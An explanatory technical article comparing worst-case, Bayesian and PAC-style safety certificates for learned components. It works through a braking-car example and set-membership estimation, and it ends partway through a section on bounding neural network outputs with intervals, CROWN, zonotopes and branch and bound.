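# Worst-Case and Bayesian Uncertainty in Certifying Learned Systems

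## What a safety certificate for a learned component claims

A learned component is a part of a machine that follows a rule an algorithm fitted to examples, not one that a person wrote down. Examples include a neural network that finds the lane in a camera image and a regression model that predicts how hard the brakes will bite. Testing shows how a component did on the test cases, but the inputs it may meet later are practically endless. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) note in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that a network can do well on a large sample and still fail on new inputs. A safety certificate is meant to go further than testing, by arguing from stated assumptions that the system around the component will keep to a safety property, either always or except with some small stated probability.

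The safety property usually takes the form of a region that the system must not leave. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, call this region the constraint set, C. In their example, a small vehicle on a race track must stay between the track boundaries and keep its speed between 0.1 and 1.5 m/s. Suppose the vehicle's policy is a neural network π that maps each state x (position, heading, speed and so on) to a control action. The state then changes at the rate f(x, π(x)), where f describes the physics. The system is a closed loop because the policy's action changes the state, which is the policy's next input. A slightly wrong steering command can therefore lead to further errors, because it moves the vehicle to states where the network may do worse.

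Control theorists often reserve the word "certificate" for a function h of the state. If h is zero or more only at states inside the safe set C, and wherever h equals zero some available action stops it from falling, then a vehicle that starts with h(x) ≥ 0 can stay safe forever. (The theorem also requires that h be smooth and have a nonzero gradient wherever it equals zero.) Such a function replaces a question about infinitely many trajectories with a check at individual states, although Wang and colleagues caution that this check may require a lot of computation.

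### A known network or an unknown system

Two quite different jobs go by the name of certifying a learned component. In one of them the analyst has the network, with every weight on file, and the open question is which inputs will arrive. Liu and colleagues write the property as

x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y,

where f is now the network: every input in the set X must give an output in the set Y. For an image classifier, X might hold all pictures within a small distance of a given picture, and Y all outputs that rank the right label first. A common benchmark, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a workshop of the US National Science Foundation, is ACAS Xu, a family of networks for preventing collisions between unmanned and other aircraft. This job needs no measurements. The network is a long formula, and the analyst has to prove something about it.

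In the other job, the analyst does not know the system and has only records of how it behaved. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys this field. Some methods fit a model to the records and then reason about the model, while others reason from the records directly. Either way, finite data cannot show everything the system might do, so the difficulty is drawing conclusions about situations outside the data. The kind of conclusion depends heavily on what the analyst knows about the noise. A known limit on the size of the measurement errors can support a proof without probabilities, whereas a known distribution of errors leads to a probabilistic result.

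Certifying a policy in closed loop usually involves both jobs, because a known network acts on brakes and tyres that nobody knows exactly. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes relations between input and output from relations between input and outcome. A proof that the network always commands hard braking near an obstacle does not prove that the car stops. Proving that also requires what the paper calls a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.

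### Randomness and ignorance

Aleatory uncertainty is variability in the thing itself, while epistemic uncertainty is the observer's ignorance, which more information can reduce. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may think the odds are even in both cases, but a dictionary can resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

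In engineering, aleatory and epistemic uncertainty occur together. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) considers a structure that fails when the load on it exceeds its resistance. Resistance and load vary randomly, with Gaussian distributions that have means of 50 and 20 and standard deviations of 10 and 4. The failure probability is then 0.27%, all of it aleatory. But nobody knows those four parameters exactly, and this uncertainty is epistemic. If the mean resistance could lie anywhere from 45 to 55, the same formula gives a failure probability anywhere from 0.06% to 1.0%. An analyst can give the epistemic part alone a worst-case treatment, by reporting that range, or a Bayesian one, by putting a probability distribution on the parameters and obtaining a distribution over failure probabilities.

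Whether uncertainty counts as randomness or ignorance depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that a person who knew the full physical state of a coin could beat even odds, so uncertainty about the toss would then be a matter of ignorance. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the same point about models that track more variables. Scatter that a simple brake model treats as noise, for example, might turn out to depend on the temperature of the discs. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further, arguing that the division is contradictory and proposing a replacement. Whatever the two kinds are called, a practical question for certification is still whether more data would shrink the uncertainty. An analyst who mistakes a fixed but unknown error for random noise that changes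 with each reading will average over it and become more confident in a wrong value as readings accumulate.

### Three forms of certificate

Write θ for whatever the analyst does not know: an input, a friction coefficient, the weights of a network. A worst-case certificate has the form

for all θ in Θ: the system is safe,

where Θ is a bounded set. The system and the set are fixed and nothing is random. "For all" ranges over every member of Θ, and a freakish value counts for as much as an ordinary one. When Θ comes from measurements it is the feasible set, which holds every value consistent with the data and the assumed error bounds.

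A Bayesian certificate has the form

P(the system is unsafe | D) ≤ η.

Here the data D are fixed and θ is random, in the sense that a probability distribution expresses the analyst's knowledge of it. The analyst starts from a prior and updates it on D to get the posterior. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, study networks that have a distribution over their weights w in place of one value for each. Their measure of safety is

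P_safe = P(for all x in T: f_w(x) ∈ S | D),

the posterior probability of weights for which every input in the set T gives an output in the safe set S. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reads it as the weighted share of networks in the posterior that meet the specification.

This "for all" ranges over inputs and is inside the probability, so P_safe is the probability that a network is safe on every input. Suppose there are ten inputs, each of which defeats a different tenth of the networks. Any single input is safe with probability 90%, but P_safe is zero because every network fails on one of the ten. The definition uses no distribution over inputs.

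In a PAC-style certificate ("probably approximately correct") one probability sits inside another:

P_D( P_z(the system fails on z) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The system and the distribution that supplies the cases are fixed, though nobody needs to know the distribution. The data D and the next case z are random. The inner probability is the failure rate. The outer probability is taken over random samples D, which may by chance contain too few hard cases. "For all" refers to distributions, so the guarantee holds whichever distribution supplies the cases, provided that D and z come from the same one. The guarantee does not cover every individual case, and Samari and colleagues warn that rare but critical failures therefore remain possible.

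A system that itself behaves randomly adds another layer of probability. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) keeps the layers separate. With confidence 1 − δ over the sampled data, at least a 1 − α₁ share of the states are ones from which the next step is safe with probability at least 1 − α₂ over the disturbances. Only α₂ describes disturbances in the world; δ concerns only the draw of the sample. The Bayesian η measures the uncertainty that remains after seeing one particular D, so a Bayesian 1% is not comparable to a PAC-style 1%.

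### Soundness, conservatism, coverage and calibration

Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if it reports that a property holds only when it does. A complete verifier also recognises every property that holds. Many fast methods give up completeness and compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every possible output and perhaps some impossible ones, for example by passing intervals through the network layer by layer. If this larger set lies within the safe region, so does the true one. If part of it lies outside, the method cannot determine whether the property holds. *FAME* (2026) describes this result as a "don't know" state, in which the property is true but the verifier cannot prove it. A method's conservatism is the gap between what is true and what it can certify.

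Definitions of soundness vary a little. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine, whereas Liu and colleagues count a false alarm as a failure of completeness. For a certificate, the main concern is a false "safe" verdict. A probabilistic method cannot rule out that error, so it counts as sound if it errs no more often than stated.

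Participants in the NSF workshop worried that over-approximating the worst case could make systems overly cautious, and that this could make them less safe. For example, a car that brakes hard for every shadow is more likely to be hit from behind.

A procedure's coverage is how often its region contains the true value over repeated data sets. A method is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the occasions on which it puts the risk of failure at 1%, about 1% should end in failure. Both measures are averages, so they can hide poor performance on particular kinds of input. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish marginal coverage, which averages over all cases, from conditional coverage, which must hold for each input. Suppose that one road in ten is wet, and that a method's regions contain the truth on every dry road and on half of the wet ones. Its marginal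 coverage is 95%, but its coverage on wet roads is only 50%. Conformal prediction, which builds regions from held-out data, guarantees only marginal coverage in its standard form.

If the prior and the noise model are right, a 95% posterior region contains the true value 95% of the time, averaged over true values drawn from the prior. At a particular true value, its coverage may be above 95% or far below it.

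All these qualities depend on assumptions. A worst-case certificate requires the truth to lie in Θ, a Bayesian one requires a sensible prior and noise model, and a PAC-style one requires future cases to be exchangeable with the test cases, meaning that shuffling old and new together would not change their joint distribution. Dalrymple and colleagues include this dependence in their definition: a verifier shows that a system meets its specification relative to a world model. They also offer a crude way to account for error in that model. If the model is wrong with probability at most p per step, a proof over n steps supports at least a (1 − p)ⁿ probability of safety. When p is one in a thousand, a proof over 1,000 steps supports only about 37%.

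### A car that must stop within 30 metres

In a simple example, a car travels at 20 m/s toward an obstacle 30 m ahead. At constant deceleration a, it needs 20²/(2a) = 200/a metres to stop, so a must be at least 6.67 m/s². The learned component simply estimates a from ten sensor readings, which range from 6.8 to 7.5 m/s² with a mean of 7.15.

If no reading is off by more than 0.5, the reading of 7.5 rules out every value below 7.0, and the reading of 6.8 rules out every value above 7.3. The feasible set is therefore [7.0, 7.3]. At the worst point in this set, the car stops in 28.6 m, which leaves 1.4 m to spare.

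A Bayesian might assume that the errors are independent and Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.25, and use a flat prior, which favours no value of a over another. The posterior is then Gaussian with mean 7.15 and standard deviation 0.25/√10 = 0.079. The threshold, 6.667, is 6.1 standard deviations below the mean, so the posterior probability that the brakes are too weak is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The central 95% of the posterior happens to run from 7.00 to 7.30, which is almost exactly the feasible set.

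Suppose a test team ignores the sensor and makes 1,000 stops in randomly drawn conditions without a collision. If the failure rate were above 0.3%, the chance of such a run would be below 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the team can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.3%. This bound is far weaker than one in two billion, but it requires no prior, noise model or formula for stopping distance. The same arithmetic applies to an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, who write that a million safe miles would show a vehicle's failure rate to be "probably" below one per million miles. A vehicle with exactly that rate has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure, so "probably" here means 63% confidence.

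If the sensor reads 0.5 too high throughout, the true deceleration is 6.65, so the car needs 30.08 m to stop and reaches the obstacle still moving at 1 m/s. The readings are unchanged, so the interval and the posterior are too, and both still certify the car without warning. An empty feasible set would reveal a problem, but that happens only if two readings are more than 1.0 apart, and a shared offset doesn't change the distance between readings. The scatter also looks normal under the Bayesian noise model, since ten readings should span 0.77 on average and these span 0.7. Over repeated sets of ten readings from this sensor, the 95% posterior interval would contain the true deceleration less than once in 100,000 sets.

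An analyst who suspected the sensor could have allowed for the offset with an error bound of 1.0, which widens the feasible set to [6.5, 7.8]. At 6.5 the car needs 30.8 m to stop, so it is rightly refused a certificate. But the same bound would also deny a certificate to a safe car that had an accurate sensor and really braked at 7.15. In the Bayesian calculation, adding an unknown constant offset with mean zero and standard deviation 0.25 raises the probability of weak brakes from one in two billion to about 3%. This one assumption changes the answer by a factor of nearly seventy million, and the ten readings give no evidence for or against it.

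Practical work relies on sensors in much the same way. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) analyses an automatic emergency braking system and takes the manufacturers' guarantees for its sensors as given. Testing can then focus on the conditions that are in doubt, which yields stronger probabilistic guarantees than testing the whole system with the same amount of computing. However, if a manufacturer's guarantee is wrong, the error carries over into the result.

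The road tests would have exposed the weak brakes at once, because at 6.65 m/s² the car hits the obstacle whatever the sensor shows, and 1,000 clean stops could not have happened. But the tests cannot reveal a change that comes after them. If the team tested on dry asphalt and a wet surface later cuts the deceleration to 5 m/s², the car needs 40 m to stop. The 0.3% bound does not cover that road, because it applies to stops drawn from the old conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that human drivers who get used to autonomous vehicles may also start to drive more aggressively around them, and a record of safe miles from before that shift might then no longer hold.

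## Estimating an unknown model when only error bounds are known

The braking-car example had one unknown number, and each sensor reading confined it to an interval. Set-membership estimation extends this reasoning to models with many unknown numbers. The analyst assumes a form for the model and a limit on the errors, then discards every combination of parameter values that contradicts a measurement, leaving what is called the feasible set.

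Take the linear system

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t),

where x is the state, u is the control input and w is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The analyst records x and u, does not know the matrices A and B, and assumes that w always lies in a known bounded set W. After T steps the feasible set is

Θ_T = { (A, B) : x(t+1) − A x(t) − B u(t) ∈ W for every t from 0 to T − 1 }.

A pair (A, B) remains a candidate if W contains the disturbance needed to explain each step. The true pair remains a candidate as long as the real disturbances stay in W. The disturbances don't have to be random, as Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership*, so the guarantee also covers disturbances that follow a pattern.

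Suppose the state x is a single number and the next state is ax + bu + w, where u is the input, a and b are unknown numbers, and |w| is at most 0.1. From state 1, an input of 1 leads to state 1.85, so a + b lies between 1.75 and 1.95. This defines a strip in the plane of a and b. From state 1, an input of −1 leads to state −0.25, so a − b lies between −0.35 and −0.15. The two strips cross in a diamond, in which a runs from 0.70 to 0.90 and b from 0.95 to 1.15. If the second input had also been 1, the strips would have been parallel and the feasible set would still be infinitely long. The data must therefore cover every direction of state and input, a condition called persistent excitation in control theory.

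### Storing the set

If W is a box, the exact feasible set is a polytope (a body with flat faces), and linear programming can answer questions about it. But every time step adds two inequalities for each state variable, so a record of 1,000 steps with four state variables produces 8,000 inequalities.

A box takes much less computation, since it needs only a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. *An interval-valued recursive estimation framework for linearly parameterized systems* (2022) updates such a box by keeping the larger of the old and new lower limits and the smaller of the old and new upper limits. But a box doesn't capture the relations between parameters. The smallest box around the diamond has twice its area, and its corner at a = 0.90 and b = 1.15 predicts a state of 2.05 when the recorded value is 1.85, an error twice the permitted size.

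An ellipsoid can tilt to follow those relations, and its description does not grow with the record. But finding the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the feasible set is generally intractable, even when the set is convex. In *Uncertainty Quantification of Set-Membership Estimation in Control and Perception*, Tang, Lasserre and Yang (2023) approximate it by solving a series of convex problems. Each problem yields an ellipsoid that encloses the set, and more computation yields a tighter one. Long records made these problems too large to solve in practice, so they first removed redundant constraints, which made up more than 90% of the total in a pendulum experiment.

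Zonotopes are symmetric polytopes built by adding line segments together. They are easy to propagate through linear equations, but the intersection of a zonotope and a strip is usually not a zonotope, so each measurement requires a new over-approximation and the number of segments needs regular trimming. All three substitutes contain the exact set, so they are sound but conservative. Li and colleagues knew of no convergence rates for such approximations.

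### Functions with limited steepness

Sometimes the analyst cannot write down a formula with unknown coefficients at all. Milanese and Novara, in *Set membership identification of nonlinear systems* (2004), assumed instead a limit on how steep the unknown function f can be. Its Lipschitz constant γ is a number such that f(x) and f(x′) never differ by more than γ times the distance between x and x′. Given readings y_k of f at points x_k, with errors of at most μ,

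max over k of ( y_k − μ − γ‖x − x_k‖ ) ≤ f(x) ≤ min over k of ( y_k + μ + γ‖x − x_k‖ ).

Each reading limits f tightly near the point where it was taken and more loosely farther away. At any point, the midpoint between the upper and lower bounds on f is the estimate with the smallest worst-case error.

The bounds depend heavily on γ. Suppose μ is 0.1 and the readings are 1.0 at x = 0 and 1.4 at x = 1. With γ = 2, the value at x = 0.5 can be anything from 0.3 to 2.1. With γ = 0.2, the two bounds meet and the value must be exactly 1.2, even though both readings are noisy. With any smaller γ, the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, so no function fits the readings. We can therefore use data to rule out values of γ that are too small, but not to confirm that a value is large enough.

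*Control of nonlinear systems* (2014) describes a validation test that finds the smallest constant consistent with the data. In this example that constant is 0.2, which leaves no uncertainty. Novara, Nicolì and Calafiore (2019), in *Nonlinear system identification in Sobolev spaces*, face the same difficulty with μ, so they multiply the smallest consistent noise bound by a safety factor slightly above 1, which they choose by judgement. Overestimating also causes problems. *NSM Converges to a k-NN Regressor Under Loose Lipschitz Estimates* (2020) shows that when γ is far too large, the midpoint turns into nearest-neighbour regression, because the closest reading fixes both bounds and the estimate just repeats that reading.

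### How fast the set shrinks

Suppose an analyst measures a constant n times, with errors spread uniformly between −1 and 1. The highest reading sets the lower end of the feasible interval and the lowest reading sets the upper end, so the width depends on how close the most extreme errors come to ±1, and averages 4/(n+1). A 95% confidence interval around the mean of the readings has a width of about 2.26/√n. With 99 readings the two widths are 0.04 and 0.23, and with 999 they are 0.004 and 0.07. Ten times the data makes the feasible interval ten times narrower, but the confidence interval only about three times narrower.

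Li and colleagues proved a similar result for linear systems, the first convergence rate for set-membership estimation in a dynamical system. With n_x state variables and n_u inputs, the diameter of the feasible set (the largest distance between two of its members) is with high probability at most of order

n_x^1.5 (n_x + n_u)² / T,

apart from logarithmic factors. The error bound for least squares, which picks the parameters with the smallest sum of squared errors, is of order √(n_x + n_u)/√T. Set membership gains on the number of samples and loses, at least on paper, on the number of dimensions.

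The proof divides the record into blocks and bounds the probability that a wrong parameter remains consistent with all of them. If a block contains enough variety, a parameter at distance δ from the truth makes a noticeable error in at least one step. If the disturbance at that step is close enough to the edge of W, on the correct side, it pushes the error over the limit and rules the parameter out. The parameter survives only if the disturbance misses that margin in every block, and the probability of this falls exponentially with the number of blocks. The result therefore requires disturbances that are independent from step to step and come arbitrarily close to their bound with positive probability. Uniform noise and Gaussian noise truncated at the bound both do so often enough to give the 1/T rate.

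For a set W of general convex shape, the standard assumption is that noise comes close to every point on the boundary. In *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems*, Xu and Li (2024) found that this assumption gives a rate of only (n_x(n_x + n_u)/T)^(1/n_x) for uniform noise. With four state variables, halving the bound would take 16 times the data. Xu and Li consider this bound too pessimistic to explain simulation results, and they obtain faster rates in some cases by requiring noise to come close to only part of the boundary.

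Zeng, Yu and Ozay (2025), in *System Identification Under Bounded Noise*, showed that no estimator can improve on the 1/T rate for stable linear systems with such noise, and that ordinary least squares stays at 1/√T because it doesn't use the bound. They also tested two hybrids, one of which moves the least-squares estimate to the nearest point of the feasible set whenever it falls outside. In a simulation with four state variables, the hybrids were as accurate as least squares on short records and converged at the faster rate on long ones. Two later papers extend the fast rate beyond linear systems. *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Bilinear Systems Identification under Bounded Noises* (2026) covers systems in which state and input multiply each other, and *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (2026) covers nonlinear systems whose unknown parameters enter linearly.

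### The Boeing 747 comparison

Li and colleagues compared the two methods on a linearised model of a Boeing 747's longitudinal flight, which has four state variables and two inputs, giving 24 unknown coefficients. Disturbances stayed within ±2 and followed either a uniform or a truncated Gaussian distribution. As the baseline, they calculated a 90% confidence region for least squares from two published formulas and used the smaller result. Over ten random runs, the feasible set was smaller than this region and shrank faster.

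The size of that advantage is hard to interpret. The formulas for the least-squares region rest on general inequalities with loose constants, as the paper acknowledges, so part of the gap comes from the formulas rather than from least squares. The simulated disturbances also satisfied the assumed bound exactly. The faster rate depends on that bound but not on the constants.

Dimension mattered less in a test than the theory suggests. For systems without inputs, with 5 to 25 state variables and 1,000 time steps, the feasible set did not grow much faster with dimension than the least-squares region. The theoretical bound in this case grows as n_x^3.5, which allows a 280-fold increase over that range. Li and colleagues suspect that the exponent is a by-product of the proof.

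Engineers rarely know the error bound exactly. Li and colleagues show that if the assumed bound is too large, the set still contains the true model, but their guarantee on its diameter never falls below an amount proportional to √n_x times the excess. For the constant with errors of ±1, assuming ±1.5 adds 1 to the width of the interval however many measurements are taken, and the confidence interval around the mean is then narrower.

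Data can help choose the bound. The smallest bound that leaves at least one parameter feasible never exceeds the true bound and approaches it as data accumulate. Li and colleagues add a shrinking margin to this estimate so that the set contains the true parameter with high probability, but this worsens the rate by another factor of √n_x. This version also beat the least-squares region in the Boeing experiment, but they set the margin's size with a tunable constant, so the experiment does not test the guarantee. Lauricella and Fagiano (2020) also estimate the noise bound from data in *Set Membership identification of linear systems with guaranteed simulation accuracy*. In both approaches, the worst-case certificate depends on an estimate that could be too low.

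### A bias of 0.05

Sinha, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control via Uncertainty Cancellation*, show how little it takes to break the method. Their toy system is

y = w₁ sin(4x₁) + w₂ tanh(x₂) + v,

with both weights equal to 0.5 and noise v uniform between −0.4 and 0.4. Given the correct bound, set membership homed in on the weights faster than a Bayesian version of least squares and with a tighter region. Then they added 0.05 to every measurement. The feasible set shrank to a region that did not contain the true weights, and after 13 measurements it was empty. The Bayesian estimate performed about as well as before.

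The collapse is unsurprising, because a measurement now eliminates the true weights whenever v exceeds 0.35, which happens one time in 16. The chance that at least one measurement does so is 57% for 13 measurements and 99.8% for 100. One violation is enough, because later measurements cannot restore a discarded parameter. Least squares does not permanently rule out any parameter, and one bad reading among many good ones has little effect on its estimate.

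Sinha and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian estimator is the much more practical of the two, but their example favors it. Both sin(4x₁) and tanh(x₂) average zero over the inputs they sampled, so a constant bias is uncorrelated with either and largely cancels out of the estimated weights. In the braking example, the unknown was a constant, so the offset shifted the posterior directly.

### Empty sets and wrong ones

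An empty feasible set proves that some assumption is false, because the true parameters would be in the set if all the assumptions held. The error bound may be too small, the model may have the wrong form, or the parameters may have changed during the recording. Least squares has no equivalent check, since it returns an estimate from any data, as *Interval straight line fitting* points out.

*Beyond Bounded Noise* (Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues, 2026) handles noise with no strict limit, such as Gaussian noise, by limiting its average size over the whole record instead of the size of each value. If the analyst assumes too small a variance, the set of models that fit the data still eventually becomes empty, which reveals the error. If the assumed variance is too large, the set may never narrow to a single model, and nothing warns the analyst. Even with the right variance, the paper's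 proven bound on the set's width shrinks only as the inverse fourth root of the number of samples.

An error bound that is too small is dangerous until the feasible set becomes empty and reveals the mistake. Before then, the set may exclude the real system, in which case a proof that a controller works for every model in the set doesn't cover the real system. Suppose again that an analyst takes readings of a constant and assumes errors of at most 1, when they actually reach 1.1. After ten readings, the feasible set is empty with probability 23%, contains the true value with probability 39%, and is non-empty but wrong in the remaining 39% or so of cases. After 50 readings, the probability that it is non-empty but wrong has fallen to about 4%, because the set is nearly always empty.

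If a sensor has a constant offset, like the braking car's, the set of models consistent with its readings may never become empty, so the error may go undetected. *Interval straight line fitting* claims that interval methods detect every outlier. This is too strong, because a bad reading can rule out the true model and still leave other models in the set.

The feasible set left by a noise bound that is too small will also look precise. In the example with errors up to 1.1, the set narrows as the readings spread further apart and is smallest just before it becomes empty. A feasible set much smaller than the assumed noise should produce is therefore a reason to doubt the noise bound.

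### Repairs and their price

The simplest fix is to use a larger bound. In the toy experiment, a bound of 0.45 instead of 0.4 would have kept the true weights in the set indefinitely. But this requires knowing how much to add. *Set-Membership Localization via Range Measurements* (2026), which locates an object from its measured distances to known points, computes the smallest enlargement of the bounds that lets the feasible set contain a ball of a chosen radius. Without the ball, the smallest enlargement that avoids contradiction can leave a single point, which may not be the true one. The radius is another safety factor that the user must choose, because the data don't determine it.

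Another repair is the relaxed intersection, which keeps every parameter that agrees with all but at most q of the measurements, so up to q outliers cannot eliminate the true parameter. *Contractor Filters* (2026) uses it to track a moving state over a window of recent measurements, and proves that the result encloses all feasible states if the window contains at most q outliers. For the constant with uniform errors of ±1, tolerating q outliers multiplies the average width of the interval by q + 1, even if no outliers occur. The set can also split into separate pieces, which makes it harder to store.

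The analyst still has to choose q. *Interval straight line fitting* raises q one step at a time until the set is no longer empty, and takes the result as the number of outliers. But this is only the smallest number that would explain the data, and the paper tests the method on no more than one or two outliers. If there is a persistent bias, the number of violations eventually exceeds any fixed q as measurements accumulate. In the toy experiment, one measurement in 16 contradicts the true weights, so 160 measurements would contain about ten violations.

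An analyst with no credible error bound can use a method that does not need one. Szentpéteri and Csáji (2024), in *Finite Sample Analysis of Distribution-Free Confidence Ellipsoids for Linear Regression*, study one that randomly flips the signs of a candidate's prediction errors. If the noise is symmetric about zero, flipping makes no systematic difference for the true parameters, so the method rejects candidates whose unflipped errors stand out from the flipped ones. The noise must also be independent, but the analyst does not need to know its distribution or a bound on it. The resulting region contains the true parameters with exactly the chosen probability. However, the guarantee is again probabilistic, and the rate is again 1/√n. A constant bias would invalidate this method too, because biased noise is not symmetric about zero.

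### Whether a worst-case design can be the riskier one

In *Risk Analysis in Robust Control*, Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007) use the problem of omitted cases to argue against worst-case design itself. A worst-case designer picks a bounding set and finds a controller that works everywhere inside it, but the real system may lie outside the set, where the guarantee doesn't hold. A probabilistic designer accepts a small risk inside the set and may get a controller that copes better outside it. If that controller's total risk is lower, the worst-case controller is less safe despite its guarantee.

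Cases that a bounding set omits are easy to find. Chen and colleagues give the example of a draining tank, where one coefficient of the linearised model grows without limit as the liquid level approaches zero, so any bounded range for it leaves out some levels. They also prove that, for a broad class of linear systems and controllers, some parameter values outside the bounding set make the closed loop unstable.

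Their main example is a system whose output y changes at the rate py + qu, where u is the control input. The unknown p is Gaussian with mean −10 and standard deviation 10, and q is Gaussian with mean 20 and standard deviation 5. Controller A filters the output before acting on it and is stable when p < 10 and p < 3q. Controller B applies a constant gain and is stable when p < 2q. The bounding set is a square that extends 17 on either side of each mean. A is stable everywhere in the square, while B is unstable in one corner that makes up 0.02% of the area. A worst-case designer must therefore choose A. Yet A is unstable with probability 2.3%, 112 times the probability for B.

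The calculation is correct, but the square is a strange choice. It covers only 91% of cases, and it extends 3.4 standard deviations in q but only 1.7 in p. A's main weakness is a large p, and the square leaves out the largest values of p. If the designer scales each side to the standard deviation of its parameter, A stays stable throughout the set until the sides reach 2.0 standard deviations from the mean, and B until they reach 2.5. B is then the better controller by the worst-case criterion, as it is in the probabilistic analysis.

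The probabilistic figures are also only accurate if their inputs are correct. If the standard deviation of q were 10 instead of 5, B's risk would rise from 0.02% to 1.3%. B would still be the safer controller, but its stated risk would be too low by a factor of more than 60.

The example shows that a controller with a proof for every value in a set can be a worse choice than one without such a proof if the set has the wrong shape, though not that worst-case reasoning is inherently riskier. Scaling the sides of the set fixes the shape but requires some idea of how widely each parameter varies, which is a drawback for anyone who turned to bounds to avoid probabilities.

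## Bounding a neural network's output over a set of inputs

Set-membership methods handle a model that is not known exactly, whereas a trained network is known and only its input is uncertain. The analyst picks a set X of inputs, such as all images in which no pixel differs from a given photograph by more than 2 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, and computes an over-approximation of the network's outputs, meaning a set that contains every output the network can produce on X. The resulting certificate applies only to inputs in X, and a small set around one photograph excludes nearly every picture that a camera will take.

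Most of the networks in this section alternate linear layers with the ReLU function. A linear layer computes z = Wx + b, where W holds the weights and b the offsets. ReLU(z) = max(0, z) then replaces each negative entry of z with zero.

### Intervals

Interval bound propagation carries a lower and an upper limit for every number through the network. If the inputs to a linear layer lie in a box with centre c and half-widths r, its outputs lie between

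Wc + b − |W|r and Wc + b + |W|r,

where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. ReLU turns an interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. A box goes in, a box comes out, and the computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

Both rules are exact for any single number, but a box does not record how its numbers are related. Take y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|, for x between −1 and 1. Each term lies in [0, 1], so interval arithmetic gives [0, 2] for their sum. The true range is [0, 1], because y = 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at once. This is called the dependency problem, and it recurs at every layer, so the final box for a deep network can be too wide to prove anything.

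### Linear bounds and zonotopes

Linear relaxation preserves some of the relations by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of constants. If z can be anything from a negative l to a positive u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. If z cannot change sign, ReLU is itself a straight line and needs no approximation. CROWN, an algorithm from 2018, starts at the output and substitutes these inequalities backwards, layer by layer, until it has two linear functions of the input that enclose the output. A box of inputs goes in, and the extremes of a linear function over a box are easy to find.

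In the example, the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. They add up to 1, so the upper bound is exact. The lower bound depends on the slopes. Equal slopes for both neurons give αx − αx = 0, which is also exact, but slopes of 1 and 0 give x, which can be as low as −1. A later version, α-CROWN, therefore adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds.

CROWN needs l and u for each hidden neuron before it can construct that neuron's linear bounds, so it repeats the backward pass for every layer. With m layers of n neurons, this takes on the order of m²n³ operations, while interval propagation takes on the order of mn². For ten layers of 1,000 neurons, CROWN therefore takes about 10,000 times as many operations.

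Zonotopes work forwards. They express every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared variables ε, each between −1 and 1. Linear layers transform this form exactly, and each ReLU whose input may change sign adds a new variable for the approximation error. Here

ReLU(x) = x/2 + 1/4 + ε₁/4 and ReLU(−x) = −x/2 + 1/4 + ε₂/4,

so the sum is 1/2 + (ε₁ + ε₂)/4, which again gives [0, 1]. A zonotope goes in and a zonotope comes out. The cost grows with the number of shared variables, since each linear layer must multiply all of them by W. The approximation is also looser than it could be. The smallest convex region around the graph of ReLU between l and u is a triangle, and the zonotope's band between two parallel lines has twice its area.

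### Branch and bound

All of this looseness comes from neurons whose sign is undecided, so a verifier can remove it by splitting the problem into cases where each sign is fixed. If x lies in [−1, 0], the first term of the example is 0 and the second is −x, so interval arithmetic bounds the output by [0, 1]. The other half of the input range gives the same bound, so a single split at 0 makes the result exact.

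Branch and bound tries to prove that a property of the network's output holds for every input in a set. It computes bounds on the output and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise it looks for a counterexample. If it finds none, it splits the problem in two and repeats the process on each part, discarding any part it proves safe. It continues until it has a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

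The verifier can split either the input ranges or the signs of neurons. Halving the range of each of the five inputs to an ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network produces 32 boxes. Doing the same for the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so verifiers usually split neurons for images. Once every neuron has a fixed sign, the network is linear and linear programming can solve the case exactly. With k undecided neurons there are at most 2ᵏ cases, so the search always ends.

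Branch and bound over neuron signs is therefore complete for ReLU networks, and so is mixed-integer programming, which represents each sign by a 0-1 variable. Intervals, CROWN and zonotopes are incomplete on their own. For smooth functions such as the sigmoid, no finite number of splits makes the network linear, and splitting may never settle a case where the output exactly touches the limit.

### Why exact verification is hard

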